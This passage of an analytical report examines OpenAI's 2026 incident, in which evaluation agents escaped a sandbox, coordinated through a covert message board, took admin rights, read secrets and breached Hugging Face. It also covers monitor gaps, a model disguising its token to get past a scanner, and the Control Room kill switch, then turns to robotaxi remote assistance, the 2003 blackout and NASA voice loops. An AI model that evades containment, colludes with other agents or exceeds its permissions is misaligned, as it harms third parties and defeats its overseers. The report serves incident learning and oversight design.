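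Formal authority to halt an expensive training run is of little use to a junior engineer who expects to get in trouble if the alarm proves false. The EU's rules will require high-risk systems to have a safe way of stopping, but having one does not make staff confident enough to use it.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it relied on a sandbox to contain the agents. They could still reach one shared service, which they used to fetch software packages. They learned to use it to leave each other notes, and later to reach the internet.

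On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left the first note, asking whether another agent could supply a missing file. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed some of the forbidden internet access and an agent using the improvised message board. OpenAI's technical report does not name the team or say whom it told.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the shared service. The next day, a tool that had detected agents scanning the network raised an alert. Responders investigated and found that the agents were using the service both as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. These were the main elements of the July breach, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Two days later, agents ran their own code inside the service for the first time, which gave them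 lasting control of it.

The agents used the service so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found signs of an intruder with administrator rights and opened a security incident. They withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they had found and had a rebuilt service running within five and a half hours. The rebuild also erased the message board as a side effect, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The leaders of the response did not know the board existed or grasp the significance of the agents' communication.

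Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again, and that afternoon they set up a new message board. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports that the agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, doing much of the work within 13 hours. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 notes and messages, and 700 took part in the attack, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, which cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

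Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

The alert that led to the discovery came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, for unusual activity by accounts linked to the shared service. At first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from the system where OpenAI stores them. They had also taken control of the machine that ran the shared service. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They called Hugging Face and learned that the two investigations overlapped.

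### Four different failures

Agents had internet access for eleven and a half days, between 8 and 19 July, before an alert exposed them. OpenAI's monitors were not running on these evaluations. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, relaying Reuters, adds that the evaluations produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, concludes that reasonable monitoring would have caught the activity. That is probably true of July, but employees had already seen the activity in May, and a security tool had caught it in June. An earlier alert in July would have given staff another chance to stop the agents, but they might again have decided not to.

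On 27 June, responders misinterpreted the alert. A test that asks models to break into software will produce alerts that look like break-ins, so they had some reason to think this one was harmless. Network scanning may be normal in such a test, but the agents were also passing messages between runs, which was abnormal because OpenAI had meant them to work alone. The team that responded on 5 July treated the break-in as a software weakness and fixed it. But the agents still tended to look for weaknesses, and they found another within about a day of restarting.

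The leaders of OpenAI's July investigation did not know about the message board, although an investigation there eight days earlier had identified it. If the June responders had recorded their finding where anyone handling a problem with the same service would see it, the July leaders would have known that they were dealing with agents that cooperated across separate runs. They might then have made the second decision differently and kept the evaluations closed for longer.

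The failure of authority is the hardest to assess because OpenAI has published so little about who held it. In its report, OpenAI writes that the on-call staff "advised" against stopping, which leaves open whether they could have stopped the run themselves. Nor does it say there who approved the restart on 7 July or what that person knew. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

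All these warnings look clearer in hindsight. To judge the decision of 27 June fairly, an outsider would need to know how many similar alerts the staff had handled and how many had come to nothing. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but used the slightly stronger "should have" in a blog post published the same day.

The independent evidence does not settle the matter. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the models' behaviour. But the account of what staff knew and decided comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which was still reviewing that part of the incident when it published its report.

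### The 30-minute rules

Under rules announced on 18 August, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags a concern. A likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers a page at any hour. Responders then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is a false alarm, and if they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. According to OpenAI's technical report, they may also end an experiment outright. By late October, the highest-priority alerts usually arrived within 15 minutes, according to Diario TI.

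In June, the run continued because nobody had concluded that it must stop. The new pause rule requires a run to stop unless somebody shows that the alert was false, so the run pauses if responders are unsure or disagree. This suits a distributed team whose members may not be able to settle an argument in half an hour.

The rule's effect depends on what counts as a false positive. The June alert was accurate, since agents were scanning the network. But a responder who considered scanning normal in a hacking test could still have called the alert a false positive and let the run continue without breaking the rule. OpenAI says it is also developing a list of behaviours that require escalation, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between runs. Had that list been in force, the message board should have been enough to trigger an escalation, whatever the responders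 thought about the scanning.

| Warning | What OpenAI did | What the later rules would require |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: a team sees messages and internet access | Nobody told the later response leaders, or they did not take it in | Escalation, even though an employee and not a monitor noticed the problem |
| 27 June: alert about scanning | Advised against stopping the run | A pause within 30 minutes of a critical page, unless staff judge it a false positive |
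| 5 July: alert after the crash | Rebuilt the service and resumed evaluations on 7 July | Approval of the restart by someone with the right to give it |
| 8 to 18 July: no alert | Nothing, until Hugging Face's announcement | Monitoring of the agents' reasoning during the evaluation |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC: alert about accounts | Began stopping runs at 17:37 | A pause by about 12:33, if a critical page goes out at once |

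The rules would have made the clearest difference on 19 July. A pause at 12:33 would have come more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. This assumes the alert would have counted as critical, which is uncertain because nobody yet knew what had caused it.

The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, the last at 5 a.m. at OpenAI's headquarters in California. Round-the-clock paging is designed for such hours, but OpenAI allows night pages only about frontier training. If that excludes evaluations, a monitor's alert about another ExploitGym run could wait from Saturday until Monday before the 30-minute countdown started.

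Even when everyone meets their deadlines, an agent that misbehaves just after an automated review could act for up to 90 minutes: 30 until the next review, up to 30 more until the alert, and up to 30 more until the pause. That would have been quick enough in July, since the agents spent days preparing. But on 11 July, Hugging Face's servers disclosed their first secrets three minutes after an agent uploaded a specially prepared file. No on-call responder could have intervened in that time, so the pause had to come during the preparation.

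### Stopping when nobody answers

The 30-minute rule still depends on someone answering the page. In August, OpenAI said it was working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the people it paged did not respond within a short period. Diario TI reports that at the end of October the company was still working on a safeguard that would pause an activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

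This safeguard requires no further judgment about the alert. A timer starts when the page goes out, and the activity pauses when the time is up. If the page is missed, the laboratory is exposed for at most half an hour, and the pause is unnecessary if the alert was false. Dismissing an alert should require a short written reason, because otherwise a tired responder could cancel the timer as easily as silencing a phone.

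Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI eventually aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Such a system would stop a run as soon as a monitor's confidence score passed a threshold, without first giving a person the chance to object. This would help with fast agents, but every false alarm above the threshold would also halt work.

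### Control Room

In July, OpenAI had no single control that could stop everything. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs on 19 July and blocked new ones on 20 July. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models responsible. On 29 July, ten days after the first runs were stopped, they found another version of a model from that family still in use and shut it down.

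Control Room is meant to make stopping a single action. Raj and CIOL describe how it works:

1. A researcher who wants to run a job in which a model acts as an agent must link it to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is acceptably safe.
2. When the job starts, its code obtains a unique identifier from Control Room.
3. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
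4. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission, and produces output only if it does.
5. To stop the job, a researcher or a monitoring system sends Control Room an instruction with the identifier. Control Room marks the job as terminated, and the engines refuse its later requests.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the engines store recent permissions and reuse them for a short time, as they receive too many requests to check each one afresh. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

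At launch, the rule that all requests are refused when Control Room fails applied only to research on frontier models, with the rest due to follow within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The rule prevents an agent from escaping control by disabling Control Room. But a fault in that one service can also halt much of the research, so OpenAI will need to keep it very reliable or its researchers will press for exceptions.

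OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because many teams write research code and it changes constantly. A safeguard inside each job would depend on every team building it correctly. The engines are fewer and more uniform, so one check covers them all. An unregistered job could still get past the check if somebody ran a model outside the system, and The Insider reports that OpenAI continually looks for such cases.

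Cutting off a model does not undo what it has done. On 20 July, responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 areas of the shared service that the agents were using for messages. Control Room would have left all of these in place, and other agents could have used them. This kind of reuse had happened on 19 July, when agents in a separate run recovered material left behind by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. Responders therefore need to clean up before they allow a restart.

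CIOL points out that OpenAI has not said how often it has used Control Room or how many false alarms have led to a stop.

### Testing the new system against July

OpenAI's main evidence of improvement is its replay of the July incident, which produced an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. These figures are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's timeline, which puts the first internet access at the start of 8 July, 76 hours before Hugging Face's servers disclosed their first secrets. They fit better with an escape late on 9 July, when an agent broke out of its sandbox and got around the network controls. If OpenAI measured from the 9 July escape, the replay does not show whether the monitors would have caught the internet access almost two days earlier.

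While investigating the incident, OpenAI also used its findings to improve its monitors' recall for the types of behaviour it involved. If the replayed monitors included those improvements, the test partly measured how well they recognised an incident they had been tuned to find. The July agents' reasoning was also unusually easy to read. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then continued. Monitors might do worse on a similar incident involving GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning is harder to monitor.

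The most important limitation of a replay is that it tests only the monitors, not the staff who respond to them. In June, staff received an alert, understood much of what was happening and let the run continue. An alert 30 hours before the breach would have helped only if the responders had acted on it. OpenAI could test whether on-call staff act on alerts by sending them a replayed one without telling them it is a drill, provided that a stop order cannot affect real work.

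An independent test by METR and Redwood Research found gaps in the monitoring. They spent three weeks trying to defeat the version OpenAI used until 21 July, before expanding it. Diario TI reports that about 10% of the Codex traffic that should have been monitored may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The monitor also ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could postpone review indefinitely by continuing to work. Settings controlled by the user's software could also switch off monitoring for new agents.

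OpenAI says it has fixed most of these weaknesses and is still working on one. METR first announced that all of them were fixed, then corrected this a week later. The test was a pilot, OpenAI could withhold confidential information from the published summary, and the testers did not assess the expanded system. Their findings still matter for the replay, because a replay relies on the monitors running on all the relevant activity, and in July they did not.

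### The September incident

The training run that reached the internet in September is better evidence than the replay, because nobody could have tuned the monitors to it in advance. The alert came within 15 minutes, and human review followed three minutes later. In July, eleven and a half days had passed before an alert exposed the agents' internet access. The two cases are not closely comparable, since the July agents were in an evaluation without these monitors, but detection had improved where the monitors ran.

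The decision did not meet the new standard. If the alert counted as critical, the 30-minute rule, then about a month old, required a pause no later than about 45 minutes after the breach. According to the times reported by NDTV, the run continued for at least another hour and three-quarters before somebody shut it down by hand. The rule exists to prevent long investigations while a run continues, although Business Today presents the team's ability to investigate during the run as an advantage.

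The confusion after the failed automatic stop is understandable, because a responder who believes the system will stop a dangerous run may assume that a run still going is safe. An unreliable automatic stop can therefore be worse than none, unless responders can see plainly on their screens whether it has worked and have instructions to stop the run themselves if it hasn't.

Afterwards, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for its frontier models while it strengthened containment. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, The Insider reports.

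### Needless stops and late ones

Stopping late has been expensive for OpenAI. After the July breach, it suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Experts estimated that the computing used to investigate the breach cost between $4 million and $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). That estimate excludes the idle time, the engineers' work and the harm to Hugging Face.

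A needless pause usually costs much less, so there is a case for pausing first and investigating afterwards. OpenAI's rule lets a run continue for up to 30 minutes while responders investigate. Pausing at once is worthwhile if

p × q × L > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the chance that the page is about a real problem, and q is the chance that a real problem becomes irreversible during the investigation. L is the loss if that happens, and C is the cost of a needless pause. Suppose a run uses 10,000 processors at $3 an hour each, so a half-hour pause costs $15,000, and one real problem in ten becomes irreversible within that half hour. With a loss of $4 million, immediate pauses save money on average if more than about one page in 28 is about a real problem. With a loss of $15 million, the threshold is about one in 100.

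All these numbers except the two loss figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out some effects that are hard to quantify. Researchers who lose work to repeated false alarms may ask for exemptions, and responders may hesitate to stop a colleague's run after wrongly stopping it three times. The result also depends heavily on precision. If only one critical page in 1,000 were real, investigating first would be better in both cases, and the laboratory would do better to improve its filters before it paused anything automatically.

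Other laboratories also have to weigh these consequences. ITPro reports that Anthropic and Meta admitted after the July breach that their own AI systems had also gone rogue. Control Room reduces the harm of a needless stop because it lets OpenAI stop one job and leave thousands of others running. This should make responders more willing to order a stop.

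## What remote supervisors see on their screens

The OpenAI staff who let the test run continue in June 2026 had an accurate alert and knew which agents had caused it, but they did not foresee what the agents would do next. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean for the task, and projecting what is likely to happen next.

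| Level | Stopped robotaxi (invented) | Software agent (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | A van is standing in the lane | The agent has opened a file of passwords |
| Meaning | The van is parked, so waiting will not help | The agent's task does not require passwords |
| What is likely next | The queue behind the car will block a junction | The agent may enter a system it has no permission to use |

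Each level of situation awareness requires different information on the screen. Camera pictures or a list of actions show the current state. To understand it, a supervisor also needs to know where the car is going, or what the agent's instructions and permissions are. To predict what will happen next, the supervisor needs the car's planned path or the agent's next step. Endsley names attention and working memory as critical limits. A supervisor who has to remember an account name while looking up its owner in another window has less attention left for what the agent is doing.

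People can look at the same display and understand it differently. Suppose a robotaxi agent and a fire dispatcher both see a picture of a stopped car. The agent sees a car waiting safely, but the dispatcher knows that a fire engine needs the street and sees an obstruction. Another camera would not give them the common ground they need to act together.

### A robotaxi agent's screen

A Waymo agent sees live pictures from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional view of what the car perceives around it, according to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024). If a pedestrian appears on camera but not in the three-dimensional view, the car has probably failed to detect them, and an agent who looked only at the three-dimensional view would miss them too.

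The agent, who has not been following the car, can also rewind the video. For example, if the live video shows a van in the lane, the recording may show that its driver walked away two minutes ago.

The car and the agent communicate mostly through questions and answers. At a building site with unusually arranged cones, the car might send a question about which lane the cones close. The agent can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, draw a suggested path. In one of Waymo's examples, a car and a truck were stuck on a narrow street. Following the agent's guidance, the car made room by pulling into a private driveway, which it would not normally enter.

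Zoox told Markey in a letter that its staff can see and hear what the car does and see what it plans to do next, which helps with Endsley's third level. Motional's agents also see the plan they are asked to approve, but they have no access to cameras or microphones inside the cabin. Tesla's operators can talk with a passenger who asks for help. Waymo tests applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition, because an agent who confuses red and green or misjudges a gap could give bad advice even when the picture is good.

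### The school bus in Austin

A ready-made question saves time but narrows what the agent has to consider. The outcome of the school bus case that Markey's office cited depended on a single yes-or-no answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four before the agent answered and one behind the Waymo, but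 nobody crashed.

Markey's office had asked whether a slow connection gave the agent an outdated picture. That now looks unlikely, because the agent was at an American centre, where the typical delay is 0.15 seconds. The car had also stopped for the bus before it sent the question, so even a picture several seconds old should have shown the same signals.

The NTSB has not yet determined the cause or described what the agent saw. The wording of the question may have contributed, because it combines whether the vehicle is a school bus with whether its signals are on. An agent who was wrong about either would answer "No". Separate questions would at least show investigators which fact the agent misjudged.

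A wrong "no" is also much more dangerous than a wrong "yes", because it sends the car past children who may be crossing the road instead of making it wait a little longer. The screen could show beside each answer what the car will do next, and the system could require a second agent to confirm any answer that releases a car past a possible school bus. Waymo had reason to treat such requests specially, because a month earlier it had told federal regulators investigating similar incidents that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software.

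### How far a car travels during the delay

The figures that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected are for one-way latency, the time a signal takes to travel in one direction between the car and the remote supervisor. At 30 mph, a car travels 13.4 metres for each second of delay.

| Connection | One-way latency | Distance at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, American centres (median) | 150 ms | 2.0 m |
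| Waymo, centres abroad (median) | 250 ms | 3.4 m |
| May Mobility, usual range | 100–140 ms | 1.3–1.9 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 6.7 m |
| Motional, car to agent | 300 ms | 4.0 m |
| Motional, agent to car | 80 ms | 1.1 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 2.7 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 4.5 m |

Aurora and Tesla gave no latency figures. The other companies' figures are not fully comparable because Waymo reports a median but no worst case, so a supervisor cannot tell how long its slowest messages take.

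A remote driver has to wait for video from the car, and the car then has to wait for the driver's command. At 30 mph, a car would travel 5.1 metres during that delay over Motional's connection, though Motional does not allow remote driving, and 6.7 metres over Waymo's connection to the Philippines. A driver who took a second to react would add 13.4 metres in either case. Delay also makes steering harder, because the driver may correct a turn a second time before seeing the effect of the first correction. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. It found no research or federal standard that sets a comparable limit for remote assistance.

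While a stopped car waits for advice, the traffic around it keeps moving, so the advice can be out of date when it arrives. Most of the delay is the time the remote agent takes to respond. Suppose an agent takes five seconds to study the scene and answer. With Waymo's median latencies, the whole exchange takes 5.3 seconds from an American centre and 5.5 seconds from one abroad. A cyclist riding at five metres a second would travel 26.5 metres in the first case and 27.5 in the second.

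The car therefore has to check the advice against its current surroundings, no matter where the agent works. Waymo describes a car that waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. May Mobility's system blocks commands that have expired. Delay is a weak argument against using overseas staff who only give advice, but it would be a serious argument against having overseas staff drive the cars remotely.

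### Tesla's collisions under remote driving

Tesla lets its remote operators drive, and federal crash reports record some collisions that happened while they were doing so. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) described the first three collisions in July. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* (2026), which cites a later count by Electrek, adds two from August.

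| Date and place | What the operator was doing | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Moving a car that would not go forward | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | Helping with navigation | A construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | Getting out of a dead-end street | A tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026, Dallas | Passing between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV | The SUV | 0.4 mph |
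| August 2026, Austin | Driving down an alley between a pole and a dumpster | The dumpster | 1 mph |

Latency could have contributed to the two faster collisions. Tesla has not published its latency figures, but during a half-second delay a car at 9 mph travels two metres. At 0.4 mph it travels nine centimetres, which matters only in a very tight gap.

The operators' limited view is a more likely explanation for the Houston collision. Tesla described the stump as "hidden" and wrote that the car had entered a grassy slope before hitting it. A driver in the seat might have noticed the car tilt, or got out to look. Electrek similarly points out that remote drivers in general have a limited view and no physical feel for the vehicle.

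In both of the faster collisions, a Tesla employee was in the car as a safety monitor, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The monitor asked for help, and the remote operator took over. The operator was therefore driving the car towards the fence with a worse view of it than the monitor had.

Tesla allows remote driving to begin only from a standstill, and its system checks connection quality and the vehicle's health before it accepts a command. These checks protect against a bad connection, but they can't reveal an obstacle, such as a stump, that no camera shows.

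Tesla was among the companies that refused to tell Markey how often their staff step in, so outsiders can't calculate how often its takeovers end in a collision. The five known collisions would be alarming if there had been 50 takeovers, but not if they were low-speed bumps among 50,000. Crash reports can't supply the rate because they leave out takeovers that end safely, which is also why, as Electrek observes, every remote intervention in them ended in a collision. Similarly, the one wrong answer in the school bus case does not show how often Waymo's agents are wrong.

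### Following a software agent's work

The main difficulty in supervising a software agent remotely is the length of its record, while a fraction of a second of network delay rarely matters. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds for ten hours records 3,600 actions. A reviewer who spent three seconds on each would need three hours and might still not understand their combined effect.

OpenAI's account of its long-running model shows why the whole sequence matters. The model disguised its authentication token to get past the scanner that had blocked it. It was trying to get other systems' successful solutions to the problem it was working on, which were private, from the system that ran the evaluation.

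Few of those steps would alarm a reviewer who saw them one at a time. Agents routinely look through files, store pieces of text, join them and send requests to other systems. The reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the blocked attempt with the later steps and with what the model was trying to obtain. OpenAI now wants reviewers to ask "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" as well as whether each action is allowed.

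The model had also written, in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the scanner. A screen that listed only commands would have left out this evidence, which was the clearest. But a model may omit or misstate its purpose, so the screen also needs to show the record of its actions.

A useful view of an agent's work therefore shows at least the goal and limits the user set, the actions taken, the permissions behind each action, and the full sequence. The limits should stay visible throughout. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions. It trained them to do better, but a supervisor who joins in the tenth hour may never have seen the instructions. In the incident where the model posted results on GitHub, a reviewer would have needed to see that action next to the instruction to use only Slack.

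Permissions matter because the same command can be harmless or serious depending on whose system it affects. OpenAI replayed a small number of past sessions with improved safeguards, which caught considerably more misconduct than before and missed only cases that OpenAI judged to be low severity. In one missed case, the model found that a computing resource had disappeared and began logging in to other machines without a good reason. Some belonged to the same user, and others, which it failed to enter, belonged to other employees. The two kinds of attempt would look almost identical in a plain list of commands, but a supervisor could quickly tell them apart if each machine were labelled with its owner.

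In another missed case, programs had stopped responding, and the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it ran. A reviewer who knew only that the model was clearing stuck programs might have approved it. To judge the command, the reviewer would have needed to see which other programs it would stop.

OpenAI gave users better tools to inspect long sessions, including the actions taken and any time the monitor intervened. A user deciding whether to resume a paused ten-hour session will probably start with a summary. A language model can write one quickly, but it may leave out an important step, so each statement in the summary should link to the original record.

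### A quiet screen in Ohio

Supervisors using any of these views assume that the information on the screen is current. FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio assumed this on the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, when their alarms had already failed. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reconstructs what the operators could see.

The alarm program stalled shortly after 2:14 p.m. while processing one event, and new data piled up behind it. Most of the control system kept collecting accurate measurements. The operators could have checked them by hand, screen by screen, but FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system, so they did not know it had stopped and had no reason to check.

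At 2:41, the main server failed and a backup took over its programs, including the stalled one. The backup failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed within three seconds took up to 59 seconds to do so. The paper charts in the control room continued to scroll, but their pens drew the last valid measurement as a flat line. Investigators found no sign that any operator noticed.

FirstEnergy's computer staff received an automatic page each time a server failed, but they did not tell the control room. At 3:08 they restarted the main server, and its diagnostics showed every program running, so they believed they had fixed the problem. But the alarm program was still frozen. They learned this only at 3:42, when an operator told them about the missing alarms. By then, three major power lines had failed after touching overgrown trees.

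Other control rooms had information that FirstEnergy's operators lacked. American Electric Power, a neighbouring company, called FirstEnergy at 2:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's system was still sending American Electric Power accurate data, but FirstEnergy's operator had received no alarm and dismissed the call as wrong or irrelevant. MISO, which coordinated the region's grid, received signals that circuit breakers had opened, but its staff missed them, partly because they had to look up which power line each breaker belonged to.

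MISO was also working from outdated information. An analyst had switched off the automatic updates of its grid model to fix an error, then went to lunch without remembering to switch them back on. Staff discovered this at about 2:40 p.m., but the model still did not work because it showed a line that had failed at 2:02 as in service. MISO did not confirm the line's status until after 3:30.

In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, the council that oversaw the reliability of the North American grid, blames decisions and failures to act and rejects a failed alarm program as an explanation. That is fair, since better screens would not have fixed the failure to trim trees. But some of those failures involved missing information, because nobody had arranged for the control room to be told if its alarms stopped.

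### Showing data age and monitor health

FirstEnergy's operators needed to see how old their data was and whether the monitoring software was working. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a lack of alarms meant that the grid was healthy or that the alarm program had stalled.

An item's age should be counted from when a sensor or program recorded it, not from when the screen last changed. FirstEnergy's charts were still moving, which made old measurements look new. Once an item passes an age limit, the screen should mark it clearly but leave it visible, because an old position still helps someone find a lost car.

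The right limit on how old the information on screen can be depends on the work. A car under remote control at 10 mph travels more than two metres in half a second, so a picture that old may be too old to steer by. Someone advising a stopped car can tolerate a delay of a few seconds. A record of an agent's actions may still be useful after several minutes if the team has a day to respond. Limits that are too strict would fill the screen with warnings whenever a mobile connection weakened, and supervisors would soon ignore them.

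Both supervisors and engineers should see the monitor's status on their screens. A green light that means only "running" is not enough. FirstEnergy's diagnostics reported "running" while the alarm program was frozen. If a laboratory already sends test alerts through the system and counts the sessions its monitors review, the supervisor's screen can show the time of the last successful test and the share of active sessions covered. For the July evaluation from which OpenAI's agents escaped, the screen would have shown that the misalignment monitors covered no sessions.

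Supervisors also need to know what to do when one of these warnings appears. FirstEnergy's operators could have checked the grid by hand and taken their neighbours' calls more seriously. A laboratory could automatically block new agent sessions while the monitor is down, much as Tesla's cars do not accept remote commands over a poor connection. Somebody has to decide whether to pause sessions already under way or watch them directly until the monitor is working again.

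## How separated teams communicate during an incident

Shortly before the 2003 blackout, a neighbouring company phoned FirstEnergy with a warning, but FirstEnergy's operator dismissed it. The two control rooms could talk to each other, but they had different ideas of what was happening.

### Common ground

Common ground is the knowledge and assumptions that people share and know they share. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe how people add to it as they talk. A speaker says something, and the listener gives evidence of having understood it, such as a nod, a sensible reply or just continued attention. Without such evidence, the speaker doesn't know whether the listener understood.

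People check more carefully that they have understood each other when exact details matter. In calls to British directory enquiries, customers repeated the telephone number back more than 70% of the time. Remote supervisors often pass on exact details such as street addresses and job identifiers. A responder who mishears one digit may stop the wrong run.

Separated teams have fewer cues about what their colleagues are doing and whether they understand. People at neighbouring desks can see a puzzled face or point at the same screen. On the telephone they still have tone and timing, but by email they lose those too. *Distance Matters* (Olson and Olson, 2000) describes a one-hour video conference between London and Chicago that started 45 minutes late. The London staff didn't know why until the first person from Chicago walked in drenched with melting snow. During an incident, they wouldn't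 have known whether their colleagues were working on the problem or still travelling to the office.

Silence is particularly hard to interpret from a distance. Cramton (2001) studied 13 student teams whose members were at universities on three continents. When someone didn't reply, teammates often guessed wrong about whether that person had agreed, disagreed or never seen the message.

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) describes a breakdown that sustains itself. One person wrongly believes a colleague knows something. The colleague doesn't realize there is anything to ask about, so doesn't ask, and the first person takes the lack of questions as confirmation.

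An airline dispatcher saw thunderstorms ahead of a flight from Dallas to Miami and arranged a new route with the captain and the first air traffic control centre. The next centre put the plane back on its original route. The captain agreed, wrongly assuming that the controllers knew about the storms. The dispatcher, busy with about 30 other flights, thought the matter was settled. The plane circled behind the storms until it ran low on fuel, and the crew then flew through them to land.

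### How much distance costs

Olson and Olson compared six software teams, each working in a shared room, with their company's usual performance. The teams produced twice as much per unit of staff time and delivered in about a third of the usual time. But they also had new training and no other projects, so sharing a room explains only part of the gain.

In *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development*, Herbsleb and Mockus (2003) found that changes involving several sites took about two and a half times as long as similar changes made at one site. The main reason seemed to be that they involved more people. The study concerns projects lasting days or months, and does not show how much slower a dispersed team is at handling an emergency.

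Olson and Olson found that distance did the most harm to tightly coupled work, in which people depend heavily on one another and have to settle ambiguities through quick exchanges. Diagnosing a strange incident is this kind of work. They advise giving such work to people in one place, but a team that covers the night from several time zones often can't. Otherwise, they advise making communication more formal, with a named person responsible for each request and an acknowledgement every time.

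*Does Distance Still Matter?* (2014), which compares four studies of global software development, agrees that common ground is important but argues that closely coupled tasks can push remote colleagues to make the extra effort that working together requires. This is plausible for a team that works together every day, but responders who meet for the first time during an emergency have had no chance to develop the habit of making that effort.

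Boundaries between teams may be a bigger problem than distance within them. *A “Distance Matters” Paradox* (2022) describes a remote organisation, observed for ten months, whose teams collaborated very well internally but struggled to work with one another. OpenAI had a similar problem in July, when the leaders of its incident response did not know what another internal team had learned about the agents' message board. According to *Literature Review*, a survey of research on distributed teams, trust also tends to be lower in such teams, and people are quicker to blame a remote colleague's character for a problem that circumstances caused.

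### NASA's voice loops

NASA used voice loops, live audio channels that many people can hear at once through their headsets, to let people in separate rooms overhear one another. For *Voice Loops as Coordination Aids in Space Shuttle Mission Control*, Patterson, Watts-Perotti and Woods watched controllers use the loops for more than 130 hours, during four shuttle missions and 27 simulations.

At NASA's shuttle mission control in Houston, the flight director sat in a front room with about 16 controllers, each responsible for one part of the shuttle, such as its electrical system. Each controller had specialist support staff in a back room. They talked over shared audio channels called voice loops. Anyone could listen to any loop, but NASA restricted who could speak on it.

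| Loop | Who usually listened | Who could speak |
|---|---|---|
| Flight Director | Every controller | The flight director and the front-room controllers |
| Air-to-Ground | Every controller | The astronauts and one controller, known as CAPCOM |
| Front-to-Back | One front-room controller and that controller's support staff | The same people |
| Conference | Controllers whose systems affected one another | The same people, when a problem involved them all |

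CAPCOM sat beside the flight director, yet the two usually talked over the loop so that everyone else could hear.

During the launch of space shuttle mission STS-76, a back-room specialist noticed that the hydraulic fluid level was dropping and told his front-room controller over their own voice loop. They estimated the leak rate separately and agreed on 0.3 to 0.6% a minute. The controller then gave the flight director the conclusion without the raw readings. Everyone listening knew that the crew would abort the climb only at 1% a minute, so nobody had to ask whether the launch would continue. The controller for the booster engines waited for a pause before making a routine report.

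After the announcement, many other controllers began listening to the hydraulic team's loop. The front-room controller first recommended cutting the mission from seven days to three, and the flight director soon asked the others how that would affect their systems. Those who had been listening had already started working out the answer.

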